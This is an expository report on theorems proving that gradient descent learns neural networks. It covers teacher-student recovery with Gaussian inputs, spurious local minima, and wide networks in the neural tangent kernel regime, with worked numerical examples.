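# Provable learning of neural networks by gradient descent: two layers, three layers, deeper and recurrent networks

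## What a proof of learning has to show

A neural network is a function that combines many simple units, called neurons, with adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm, nearly always some version of gradient descent, adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. This works well in practice, but mathematicians can only partly explain why. Theorems about provable learning show that, for a given family of networks, a training algorithm and some conditions on the data, training from random weights produces a network that predicts well on new data. Such theorems exist for networks with one or two hidden layers and, under narrower conditions, for deeper networks and for recurrent networks, which read a sequence by applying the same weights at every step.

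### Networks, losses and training

The simplest case has one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ_i a_i σ(w_i·x + b_i), for i from 1 to m.

The input x is a list of d numbers. Neuron i computes the weighted sum w_i·x, adds a number b_i called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. The output weights a_i then add up the m neurons, and m is the width. Theorists call this a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights; a three-layer network has two hidden layers. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

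σ(z) = max(z, 0).

The training data are N examples (x, y), drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A loss function scores the network's prediction f(x) against the label y. For numerical labels it is usually the squared loss, ½(f(x) − y)². For labels +1 and −1 it is often the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), which for y = 1 is about 0.05 when the network outputs 3 and about 3.05 when it outputs −3. The training loss is the average loss over the N examples, and the test loss is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. A learning theorem has to bound the test loss, even though training uses only the training loss.

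Gradient descent repeatedly moves the trained weights θ a small distance η in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η ∇L_train(θ_t).

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient of the loss ℓ on a single random example, or a small batch, in place of the full average:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η ∇ℓ(f(x_t; θ_t), y_t).

The starting weights are random because neurons that started with identical weights would receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a network of any width would behave like a single neuron. In *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) draw every entry of every w_i from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m.

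### Existence, search and prediction

Three things can go wrong. The family may contain no good network (a failure of representation), gradient descent may not find the good one (optimization), or the network it finds may fit the examples and fail on new data (generalization). Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, makes the split exact. Let f be the trained network and g any fixed reference network from the same family. Then

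L_test(f) = (L_test(f) − L_train(f)) + (L_train(f) − L_train(g)) + (L_train(g) − L_test(g)) + L_test(g).

The first term measures generalization, the second optimization and the last representation. The third is usually easy to bound, because g does not depend on the sample and ordinary averaging applies. Suppose g has test loss 0.02 and training loss 0.03, and the trained network has training loss 0.04 and test loss 0.10. The four terms are then 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, so generalization accounts for most of the network's test loss.

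Representation is the oldest part of the theory. Telgarsky gives a short proof that a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds ρ can be approximated to within ε by about ρ/ε neurons, each of which jumps from 0 to 1 at some point. The proof places a jump every ε/ρ along the interval and sets its height to the change in the function since the previous jump. For ρ = 5 and ε = 0.01, that takes 500 neurons. But the construction sets the output weights from the function the learner is trying to find, so it gives no method for learning them from examples. It also scales badly with dimension, because the analogous construction in d dimensions uses boxes of side δ and needs at least 1/δ^d neurons, or 10^20 for δ = 0.1 and d = 20.

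Optimization is hard because the loss is non-convex in the hidden weights. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, and all its local minima are global. The loss can violate the first property even for a network with two ReLU neurons and both output weights fixed at 1. Suppose the target is max(x_1, 0) + max(x_2, 0). The hidden weights w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1) give zero loss, and so does swapping them. Halfway between these solutions, both neurons have weights (½, ½), and the network computes max(x_1 + x_2, 0). At x = (1, −1) its output is 0, but the target is 1. On standard Gaussian inputs, half the expected squared error at the midpoint is about 0.09, whereas a convex loss would be zero there.

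This symmetry is harmless by itself, but gradient descent can get stuck at a spurious local minimum, a point where no small change of the weights lowers the loss although a better network exists elsewhere. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. Their targets were sums of k ReLU neurons with orthogonal weight vectors, the inputs were Gaussian, and the trained network also had k neurons, so a perfect solution always existed. They ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts per size on the exact expected loss, which removes sampling error. The share of runs that got stuck was 0.3% for k = 6, 34.6% for k = 10 and 94% for k = 20. For k = 19, adding one neuron to the trained network cut the share from 93.4% to 49.1%. With two or more extra neurons, they found no bad minima in networks of up to 20 neurons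 in total.

Enough width does not, in general, remove spurious minima. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a target with three ReLU neurons and two-dimensional Gaussian inputs for which spurious minima persist at every width from three upwards, and they checked the proof by computer. Wide networks can still train well in such cases, since random starts may rarely lead to a bad minimum. So a proof that relies on width usually has to follow the path of gradient descent from its random start, rather than only inspect the landscape.

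One way to avoid non-convexity is to fix the hidden weights w_i and biases b_i and train only the output weights a_i. The output is linear in the a_i, so the usual losses are convex in them, and gradient descent reliably finds the best values. Many proofs contain a step of this kind. However, the resulting learner is weaker. In experiments by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, training the output layer alone performed much worse than training the hidden layers.

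Generalization does not follow from successful training either. In the experiments of *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), standard image networks reached zero training error on randomly assigned labels and took only a small constant factor longer to train. Their test error was at chance level because the labels were random. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if these networks could express only simple functions, their training error on random labels would have been high. The same networks predict well when the labels are real. A proof of generalization therefore cannot rely on the architecture and algorithm alone and has to use some property of the labels.

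Separate theorems on representation, optimization and generalization also can't simply be combined into a proof of learning, because each may concern a different network. A representation proof may produce a network with enormous weights, a generalization bound may hold only for networks with small weights, and gradient descent may find neither kind of network. Allen-Zhu and colleagues raise this objection to earlier generalization bounds, which assume a network with low complexity and small training loss without showing that training finds one. Conversely, several proofs that very wide networks reach zero training loss hold for random labels too, so they cannot imply learning.

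### What a theorem promises

The target function is the unknown function that produces the labels, exactly or approximately. A theorem covers a whole set of target functions, called the target class (or "concept class" in many papers), such as all two-layer networks with at most p neurons and a smooth activation. In exact learning, some member of the class fits the labels perfectly, and the theorem guarantees a test loss below any chosen ε. Agnostic learning doesn't assume a perfect fit. If OPT is the lowest test loss within the class, the trained network must reach a loss of at most OPT + ε, which is 0.11 when OPT = 0.10 and ε = 0.01. Some guarantees are looser. For example, the three-layer theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues guarantees only (1 + γ)OPT + ε for a constant γ of at most ¼, which is 0.135 for the same OPT and ε when γ = ¼.

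The trained network is usually overparameterized, meaning it has far more weights than the target or the number of examples requires. This tends to make optimization easier and generalization harder to prove, since classical bounds grow with the number of weights. Sample complexity is the number of training examples sufficient for a given test error, and in a good theorem it is nearly independent of the network's width. In the two-layer theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, it grows only logarithmically with the width m.

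Layerwise training means training one layer at a time while the others are fixed or unused. It can turn a non-convex problem into a sequence of convex ones. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, train a deep network this way, and each stage is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Practitioners normally train all layers at once, so a layerwise theorem proves that a deep network can learn a task, but not that it would do so under standard training.

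### Assumptions about the inputs

A distribution-specific theorem holds only for certain input distributions, such as Gaussian vectors or well-separated clusters. A distribution-free theorem restricts the target class but allows any input distribution, apart from normalisation (e.g. all inputs have length 1). Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, defines distribution-free learning as requiring one algorithm to reach expected error ε for every input distribution and every target in the class.

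The distinction matters because the same target can be easy to learn under one distribution and infeasible under another. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, give the example of parity, which depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Gradient descent on networks can find parity extremely hard to learn on uniformly random bits, but much easier on biased bits. Suppose the bits are written as +1 and −1 and the label is the product of three of them. If the bits are uniform, the label has zero correlation with every single bit. If each bit is independently +1 with probability ¾, the average of label times bit is 0.25 for the three relevant bits and 0.0625 for all others, and this difference can show up in the gradient.

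A proof of learning has to restrict the inputs or the weights. Without any restriction, even two-layer ReLU networks are computationally hard to learn under cryptographic assumptions, as *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) recounts. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) gives evidence that neither well-behaved inputs nor well-behaved targets are enough on their own for gradient methods.

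Dropping the assumption on the inputs also limits what can be learned. Karchmer and Malach proved that if mini-batch SGD learns a class under every input distribution, then most functions in the class are close to a weighted sum of polynomially many random features, which are nonlinear functions drawn at random in advance. The theorem allows exceptions. Barzilai found a class that a two-layer ReLU network learns under every input distribution within time R, although the number of fixed features needed to handle every function in the class grows faster than any power of R.

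Papers use "structured" to describe inputs in two opposite ways. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?*, call Gaussian or separable inputs structured because these assumptions restrict the distribution. Ren and colleagues criticize most theory for considering only "unstructured inputs", and the works they list include several with Gaussian inputs. They are contrasting these with hierarchical inputs, in which large parts are made of smaller ones, as sentences are made of phrases and phrases of words. A Gaussian vector is therefore structured in the first sense but not the second. The theorem of Ren and colleagues is distribution-specific, though a hasty reader might think it makes no assumptions about the inputs. Instead of "structured", the rest of this report uses "distribution-specific" or "distribution-free" for whether a result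 restricts the input distribution, and "hierarchical" for inputs made of nested parts.

### A checklist for reading a theorem

Theorems with similar main claims can rest on very different assumptions, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, argues that a useful account of the theory has to state those assumptions clearly. Seven entries cover most of what matters for a learning theorem.

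1. Inputs: any distribution, or a particular one? Normalisation is harmless, and a Gaussian assumption usually is not.
2. Target: which class, and must the labels fit it exactly?
3. Trained weights: all of them, or one layer while the rest keep their random values?
4. Algorithm: plain SGD, or added noise, special first steps and a layer-by-layer schedule? The guarantee may also concern an average over training steps instead of the final network.
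5. Width: how does it grow with the input dimension d, the accuracy 1/ε and the complexity of the target? "Polynomial" can hide large numbers. The complexity measure of Allen-Zhu and colleagues contains a constant for which they suggest 10^4, and for the activation z² it already exceeds 10^8.
6. Samples: does the number depend on the width?
7. Steps: together with width, these determine the running time.

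The table applies the list to three theorems. In the middle column, q is the number of blocks of input bits and d = q³, so the bound grows roughly like exp(d^(2/9)). This is faster than any polynomial in d but much slower than exponential.

| | Allen-Zhu and colleagues, two layers | Barzilai, two layers | Ren and colleagues, L layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Any distribution on vectors of length 1 | Any distribution on strings of q³ bits | Sequences generated by a tree of rewriting rules, with L levels and r rules per symbol |
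| Target | Sums of p smooth neurons, k outputs; agnostic | "At least one of q conditions holds", each an AND over its own known block of bits; exact | The symbol at the root of the tree; exact |
| Trained weights | Hidden weights only | Hidden layer, then output layer | One weight matrix per level, starting at the input |
| Algorithm | SGD | One noisy step using only gradient signs, then SGD | Layerwise gradient descent |
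| Width | Polynomial in 1/ε and target complexity | Weights times samples at most exp(O(q^(2/3) log²(q/ε))) | Polynomial in r^L and the other tree parameters |
| Samples | Polynomial in p, k and log m, divided by ε² | Within the same bound | About r^L, times smaller factors |
| Steps | About p²k³/ε², times a complexity factor | One on the hidden layer, then one per remaining sample | Polynomial in r^L and the other tree parameters |

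## Recovering a hidden network from Gaussian inputs

Safran and Shamir saw gradient descent get stuck in a standard test case, the teacher-student setting. A small teacher network with unknown weights v_1, ..., v_k produces the labels y = Σ_j σ(v_j·x). The inputs x are standard Gaussian vectors, with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. The learner trains a student network of the same form, with n neurons and weights w_1, ..., w_n, to match the labels. When n ≥ k, some student matches them exactly. Most of the theorems also assume training on the expected loss, called the population loss in this setting, so the only remaining question is whether optimization succeeds.

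### The loss as a function of angles

Expanding the squared difference between student and teacher leaves averages of products of two neurons. For weight vectors w and v at angle θ, the average is

K(w, v) = E[σ(w·x)σ(v·x)] = (|w||v|/2π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

*Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs* (Brutzkus and Globerson, 2017) credits this formula to Cho and Saul (2009). The two neurons' outputs depend only on the projection of x onto the plane of w and v. This projection is Gaussian, so its direction is uniformly random and its mean squared length is 2. Both neurons are active only if that direction lies in a wedge of angle π − θ, and integrating the product of two cosines over the wedge gives the formula. For unit vectors, K is ½ if they coincide, about 0.159 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite.

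Half the expected squared error is then

L = ½ Σ_(i,j) K(w_i, w_j) − Σ_(i,j) K(w_i, v_j) + ½ Σ_(i,j) K(v_i, v_j).

The middle sum lowers the loss when student neurons point towards teacher neurons, and the first sum raises it when student neurons point the same way as each other. No expectation is left, only lengths and angles, and the gradient has a closed form too:

∂K/∂w = (1/2π)(|v| sin θ · w/|w| + (π − θ) v).

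### One neuron and one shared filter

With one student neuron of length r and one teacher neuron of length 1, the loss is

L(r, θ) = r²/4 + 1/4 − (r/2π)(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

The derivative of the loss in θ is r(π − θ) sin θ/(2π), which is positive at every angle strictly between 0 and π. Turning w towards v therefore always lowers the loss. At θ = 0 the loss is (r − 1)²/4, which is smallest at r = 1. The only bad start is a w that points exactly away from v, which shrinks to zero without turning. A random start points in that direction with probability zero.

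Suppose w starts with length 1 at right angles to v, where the loss is 0.341. One gradient step of size 1 reduces the angle to 69° and the loss to 0.192, and a second step reduces them to 44° and 0.106. The length of w falls to 0.67 over these two steps, and later steps bring it back up towards 1.

Brutzkus and Globerson extended this argument to a small convolutional network, which splits the input into k separate blocks, applies the same weight vector w (the filter) to each block, and averages the k ReLU outputs. For arbitrary inputs and k ≥ 2, they proved that finding a w with squared error below 1/(4k⁵d) is NP-complete, even if some w fits the labels perfectly. Their proof encodes in the inputs a set-splitting problem, in which a set must be divided into k groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely inside one group.

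The same network is easy to learn when the inputs are Gaussian. Gradient descent on the population loss, from a random start on the unit sphere, reaches a loss of order ε in about 1/ε² steps with high probability. The loss again depends only on the length of w and its angle to the true filter w*. It has one misleading stationary point, a saddle (a point with zero gradient that is neither a minimum nor a maximum), which lies in the direction opposite w*, at about −0.24w* for k = 2. Gradient descent never reaches this saddle because the angle to w* shrinks at every step.

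They also trained the network on 800 Gaussian inputs and, separately, on 800 inputs built from a set-splitting puzzle, using the same w* to label both sets. The optimizer AdaGrad recovered w* on the Gaussian inputs. On the puzzle inputs it stopped at a loss of 0.06, compared with roughly 0.1 for all-zero weights.

If the blocks overlap, however, gradient descent can fail even with Gaussian inputs. In a two-weight example, it gets stuck with probability at least ¼. For each of more than 1,200 overlapping targets, at least 1 in 17 random starts led to the global minimum. At that rate, the probability that at least one of 50 independent restarts succeeds is about 95%.

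### Supplying a good starting point

When the teacher has several unrelated neurons, no single angle determines the loss. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2017) handled this case in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* by computing a starting point close to the teacher and running gradient descent only from there.

The starting point comes from moments, which are averages of the label times a polynomial in the input. For Gaussian inputs and suitable polynomials, each moment is a weighted sum over teacher neurons of powers of their directions. The second moment is a matrix that gives the subspace spanned by the teacher's weight vectors. A higher moment is a three- or four-way array, and decomposing it separates the individual directions. For ReLU the third moment vanishes, so the method uses the fourth. Finding the subspace first reduces the array to be decomposed to k × k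 × k, which keeps the number of samples linear in the input dimension d.

Near the teacher's weights, the loss curves upwards in every direction, and each gradient step cuts the squared distance to those weights by a constant factor. The whole procedure uses about d log(1/ε) samples, times a polynomial in k and in a conditioning number, which is 1 for orthogonal weight vectors but can be exponential in k for nearly linearly dependent ones.

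The weight vectors must also be linearly independent, the labels must be free of noise, and the proof requires fresh samples at every step. The full guarantee needs a smooth activation such as max(z, 0)². For ordinary ReLU, Zhong and colleagues proved the upward curvature but not convergence. In experiments with k = 5, d = 10 and 10,000 samples, gradient descent converged from the computed starting point but failed when both layers started at random.

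### Bad minima and extra neurons

Safran and Shamir proved that when the student has as many neurons as the teacher, and the teacher vectors are orthogonal with length 1, the population loss has bad local minima at every size from 6 to 20 neurons. Their runs from random starts got stuck more often as the size grew over this range. The minima persist in any higher input dimension, and they also exist for nearly all teachers with random Gaussian weights when the dimension is high.

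The proof is partly numerical because it lacks a formula for the stationary points. It runs gradient descent until the gradient nearly vanishes, then uses guaranteed-precision arithmetic to bound the gradient, the curvature and the third derivatives at the computed point. A Taylor expansion with these bounds shows that a true local minimum lies within a distance of about 0.000002 from that point, and that its loss is not zero.

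At k = 6, five of the student neurons at the bad minimum nearly match one teacher neuron each, but they also lean slightly towards the sixth teacher direction. The remaining student neuron points away from that direction. Turning it around would eventually lower the loss, but every small change raises the loss. The loss at this minimum is 0.025, so about 2.5% of the label variance is unexplained. At k = 20, the average stuck run leaves only about 1% unexplained. A stuck student therefore predicts the labels fairly well, though it has not recovered the teacher.

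Extra neurons help because, at every bad minimum, some new neuron would reduce the loss. To see this, add a student neuron with a tiny weight εu, where u has length 1. The loss changes by about −ε E[(f*(x) − f(x))σ(u·x)], where f* is the teacher and f the current student. The loss is convex in the function the student computes, so if no direction u lowered it, f would already be the best sum of ReLU neurons of any width, and its loss would be zero. There can still be other bad minima in which all n + 1 neurons are in use, and Safran and Shamir proved that these exist for k = 8 and for k from 10 to 19. However, their runs reached bad minima much less often with the extra neuron.

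Extra neurons make the student easier to train from far away, but they also make the landscape around the solution harder to analyse. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that the loss is strongly convex near the solution when the student and teacher have equal size, but not even locally convex when the student is larger. One reason is that two student neurons can split a teacher neuron v into cv and (1 − c)v for any c between 0 and 1, so the solutions are no longer isolated points. In most directions, though, the gradient still points back towards the solution strongly enough to guarantee progress.

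### From a low loss to the right directions

Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, analysed this harder local problem for ReLU students of any sufficient width, with output weights a_i of either sign. Their teacher is f*(x) = Σ a_i* σ(w_i*·x) plus a linear term and a constant. The inputs are Gaussian, and the theorem makes three assumptions about the teacher:

- its weight vectors span a subspace of dimension r, much smaller than d;
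- any two of them differ in direction by at least some fixed angle;
- the matrix Σ a_i* w_i* w_i*ᵀ has rank r, so the quadratic part of the target reveals the whole subspace.

The training loss includes weight decay, a penalty (λ/2)(Σ a_i² + Σ |w_i|²), and the proof relies on it. Two student neurons with equal directions and opposite output weights cancel, so removing them leaves the squared error unchanged but lowers the penalty. When the two layers are balanced, with |a_i| = |w_i|, the penalty equals λ Σ |a_i||w_i|. This favours a few neurons pointing in exactly the right directions over many whose sum is only roughly right.

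The local theorem applies when training starts with a small enough gap ζ between the current penalized loss and the best penalized loss at any width. Specifically, ζ must be at most a constant times λ^(9/5), where the constant depends only on the teacher. If that constant were 1, λ = 0.01 would require a gap below about 0.00025. From there, gradient descent reduces ζ until it is of order λ², or 0.0001. The schedule then halves λ and repeats, so the penalty shrinks toward zero and the student approaches the teacher.

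In the limit, every student neuron either vanishes or aligns with a teacher neuron, pointing in the same or the opposite direction. Opposite directions count as aligned because σ(z) = z + σ(−z), and the student's own linear term can absorb the difference. Several student neurons may align with the same teacher neuron. This result is much stronger than finding the subspace spanned by the teacher neurons, which the first gradient steps achieve. A student that stops training its hidden layer at that point needs about (1/ε)^(O(r)) neurons for error ε, whereas here the width depends only on the teacher.

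To reach the local region, however, the algorithm first subtracts the constant and linear parts from the labels, takes one gradient step, and solves a convex problem for the output weights with the hidden directions fixed. It trains both layers together only after these steps. Zhou and Ge say that convergence of joint training between the early and final stages remains an open problem.

### Two neurons from start to finish

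The smallest interesting case, with two neurons, is now almost fully understood. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a student with two neurons learning from two teacher neurons of length 1 at an angle of at most 90°. It proves that every stationary point with both student weights nonzero is either the solution or a saddle, which settles a 2017 conjecture of Tian for these angles. It also proves that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, converges to the solution from almost every start.

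Starting from small, balanced weights, training has two phases. Both student neurons first turn towards the bisector of the teacher's directions and grow until they reach a saddle where they coincide. For the target max(x_1, 0) + max(x_2, 0), both weights at the saddle are about (0.53, 0.53), close to the midpoint used to show that the loss is non-convex. The neurons then separate, slowly at first because their initial difference is tiny. Under suitable conditions on the starting weights, the separation time grows with the logarithm of the dimension d. With the weight scale fixed and small enough, raising d a hundredfold adds about 2.3 units of training time. A random start meets those conditions with constant probability but not with high probability, and extending the timing result remains an open problem.

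Results are less clean when the output weights also vary. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent on both layers of a two-neuron ReLU network learns a linear target from finitely many Gaussian samples, reusing the same samples at every step. Plain Gaussian starting weights fail with constant probability, so the theorem modifies them slightly. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) studied two teacher neurons, keeping the student's output weights at their optimal values. They found no bad minima when the teacher's output weights have the same sign. When the signs are opposite, there are bad minima in which both student neurons align with the same teacher neuron, but fewer starting points lead to them as the angle between the teacher neurons grows. In larger networks, teachers with widely spread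 directions were almost always the easiest to recover.

### What depends on the Gaussian inputs

The angle formula holds up to the constant factor E|x|²/d for all rotationally symmetric input distributions, not just Gaussian ones, because the product of two ReLU outputs without biases scales with |x|². Results that use only this formula therefore also apply, for example, to inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere.

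These arguments need more than inputs with the mean and covariance of a Gaussian. Suppose that x takes the four values (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2) with equal probability, so that its coordinates are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. For w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the average product of the two neurons' outputs is 0. Rotating both vectors by 45° changes it to 0.25, although their lengths and the angle between them stay the same. The loss is therefore no longer a function of lengths and angles alone, as the arguments require.

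Results for infinite Gaussian data can also miss failures that occur with finite data. Sandbrink and colleagues showed that with infinite data, and with its output weight at the optimal value, a single neuron with a bias always converges, although the bias sometimes moves far out first. With finite data, a neuron that moves beyond every example can stay there. In their simulations of ordinary gradient flow, this happened to many neurons that started at a large angle to the teacher.

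The moment methods use more than symmetry, since they rely on the exact polynomials associated with a Gaussian. In *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, Zheng (2026) gives an algorithm that learns any sum of k bias-free ReLU neurons with positive output weights in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε, even if the hidden directions are arbitrarily close or linearly dependent. When no such network fits the labels, the error guarantee is roughly k³ times the best achievable approximation error. The algorithm is not gradient descent, and it uses a Gaussian identity for every estimate of the hidden directions.

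## Wide networks whose weights barely move

The proofs for Gaussian inputs follow each neuron until it lines up with a teacher neuron. Other proofs avoid this by making the network very wide. Each neuron then has to move only slightly for the network to fit the data, so it is enough to analyze the loss near the random starting weights. Theorists call this the near-initialization regime, or lazy training. It allows far more general inputs but limits what the network can learn.

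### Why small movements are enough

Let f(x) = Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x) be a ReLU network with m neurons and an input x of length 1. Each output weight a_r is drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 and kept fixed, and each entry of w_r is initially drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1/m. At the start, w_r·x is typically about 1/√m in size. The m terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output has a standard deviation of about 0.71 at every width.

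If each active neuron moves a distance of 10/m in whichever direction raises the output at x, the changes do not cancel. About m/2 neurons are active and each adds 0.8 × 10/m on average, so the output rises by about 4, again at every width.

A neuron switches on or off at x only if w_r·x changes sign. Moving w_r by 10/m can cause this only if w_r·x started within 10/m of zero, which has probability at most 8/√m, or 8% for m = 10,000 and 0.8% for m = 1,000,000.

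Few switches mean that training is almost linear. The gradient of f with respect to w_r is a_r x if the neuron is on and zero if it is off, so it depends on the hidden weights only through the on/off pattern. If the pattern stays as it was at the start, the network computes

g(x) = Σ_r a_r (w_r·x) · 1[w_r(0)·x ≥ 0],

where w_r(0) is the starting weight vector and the last factor is 1 if the neuron was on at the start and 0 otherwise. This function is linear in the trained weights, so training g is a convex problem. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, point out that this amounts to fitting a linear predictor on random features that training never changes.

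### Learning well-separated clusters

In *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data*, Li and Liang (2018) used this idea to prove a theorem about test error. Their data have k classes, and each class is a mixture of l clusters, much as images of the digit 1 come in several writing styles. All inputs have length 1. Clusters from different classes are at least δ apart, and each cluster has a diameter of at most δ/(8l). Clusters of the same class may be close together.

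The classes need not be linearly separable. Ignoring the normalisation, one class could have clusters around (0, 0) and (2, 2) and the other around (0, 2) and (2, 0), so that no straight line separates them. If each cluster has diameter 0.1, opposite classes are 1.9 apart. This satisfies the condition for l = 2, which allows a diameter of up to 1.9/16, or about 0.12.

Li and Liang train only the hidden weights, using SGD with a fresh batch of examples at each step. The loss is cross-entropy, the logistic loss extended to several classes. For any ε, they prove that a network whose width m exceeds a certain polynomial in k, l, 1/δ and 1/ε will, with high probability, misclassify at most a fraction ε of new inputs after training. The number of steps and the batch size are polynomial in the same quantities and log m. None of these bounds depends on the input dimension, and the amount of data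 depends on the width only through log m, so wider networks need little extra data.

The proof is easiest to follow when each cluster is a single point and every step uses the full gradient. It compares the true gradient with a frozen gradient, which uses each neuron's on/off pattern from the start of training but the network's current outputs.

**The two gradients agree for most neurons.** Each neuron's gradient has bounded length, so in t steps of size η no neuron moves further than about ηt, up to logarithmic factors. If training lasts about τ/η steps for some threshold τ, any neuron with |w_r(0)·x| ≥ τ at all kl points keeps its pattern throughout, so its true gradient equals its frozen gradient. The remaining neurons make up at most a fraction eτkl√m of the total, because w_r(0)·x is Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√m and rarely falls within τ of zero.

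The frozen gradient is large while the error is large, because the kink in the ReLU keeps the contributions of different points from cancelling. Suppose a neuron's on/off boundary passes very close to one misclassified point but not close to any point of another class. As the neuron's starting weights shift slightly along that point, the point's contribution bends where the neuron switches on, while the contributions of the other classes change linearly. Points of the same class can bend only in the same direction, so the bend survives and the total cannot stay near zero. Li and Liang show that this gives a large gradient to a fraction of order δ/(kl) of the neurons.

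Treating k, l and δ as constants, each step lowers the loss by an amount of order ηmε² until the error falls below ε, so training needs about 1/(ηmε²) steps. The two gradients agree well enough for about ε/(η√m) steps, which is long enough to finish training once m exceeds roughly 1/ε⁶. For ε = 0.1, this means a million neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Li and Liang also trained such networks on synthetic data with 10 classes, two clusters per class and 1,000 input dimensions. Test accuracy reached 100%, fewer than 10% of the on/off patterns changed, and the weights moved by less than 10% of their initial size. The results on handwritten digits were similar but weaker.

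The same network can fit random labels, because each of the N training examples can be treated as its own cluster of diameter zero. The assumptions then hold with l = N and with δ equal to the smallest distance between two examples, so a network of width polynomial in N and 1/δ fits any labels. If the labels follow a few well-separated clusters, the same width works, but the number of examples and steps needed depends on those few clusters.

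### The matrix that sets the training speed

The width that Li and Liang's theorem requires grows as ε shrinks, so the theorem does not show that a network of fixed width reaches zero loss. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) removed this dependence for the squared loss and dropped the cluster assumption in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*. They write the network as (1/√m) Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x), fix each a_r at +1 or −1, and draw the initial w_r from a standard Gaussian.

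Their proof tracks the predictions instead of the weights. Let u(t) be the vector of predictions on the N training inputs at time t, and y the vector of labels. Under gradient flow,

du/dt = H(t)(y − u(t)),

where H_ij(t) is x_i·x_j times the share of neurons active on both x_i and x_j. At the start, a very wide network has this share close to its expected value. For inputs at angle θ_ij, a neuron is active on both with probability (π − θ_ij)/(2π), by the same wedge argument that gave the Gaussian loss formula. The limiting matrix for unit inputs is therefore

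H_ij = x_i·x_j (π − θ_ij)/(2π).

Its smallest eigenvalue, λ0, is the slowest rate at which any pattern of errors shrinks. Du and colleagues prove that λ0 is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

The theorem assumes bounded labels. If the step size is at most of order λ0/N² and the width is at least of order

N⁶/(λ0⁴ρ³),

then, with probability at least 1 − ρ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the bound on the squared training error by 1 − ηλ0/2. The width does not depend on the target accuracy.

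The exponents come from comparing two distances. The smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays above λ0/2 as long as no neuron moves further than about ρλ0/N². While the eigenvalue stays above this bound, the error falls so quickly that no neuron moves further than about N/(λ0√(ρm)). The second distance is smaller than the first when m exceeds the stated width. Small movement and fast convergence each depend on the other, so Du and colleagues argue by contradiction. At the first moment when either property failed, the other would have held up to then and would have prevented the failure.

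With two inputs at an angle θ, the eigenvalues of H are ½ ± cos θ (π − θ)/(2π). At 60 degrees the off-diagonal entry is 1/6 and λ0 is 1/3. At 10 degrees the entry is 0.465 and λ0 is 0.035. The width bound scales as λ0⁻⁴, so it is about 8,300 times larger at 10 degrees than at 60.

This theorem concerns only training error, since it holds for every set of bounded labels, including random ones. Du and colleagues tested it with 1,000 random unit vectors as inputs and Gaussian noise as labels. Wider networks converged faster, and their neurons moved less and switched less often.

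### The neural tangent kernel

The matrix H is an instance of a more general object. For any network f with weights w, the neural tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(x′),

which measures how much a small gradient step on x′ changes the prediction at x. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in 2018 and showed that it stays fixed during training as the width goes to infinity. The network then behaves like its first-order expansion around the starting weights,

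f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w(0)) + ∇_w f(x; w(0)) · (w − w(0)).

This turns training into a kernel method, whose predictor is a weighted sum Σ_i c_i K(x_i, x) over the training inputs. Du and colleagues train only the hidden weights, and their H is the kernel evaluated on pairs of training inputs.

The kernel also shows why λ0 often greatly underestimates the speed of training. For the two inputs at 10 degrees, the eigenvectors of H are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.965, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.035. If the network starts at zero output and both labels are 1, the error lies along (1, 1) and shrinks quickly. If the labels are 1 and −1, so that two nearly identical inputs have opposite labels, the error lies along (1, −1) and shrinks about 28 times more slowly.

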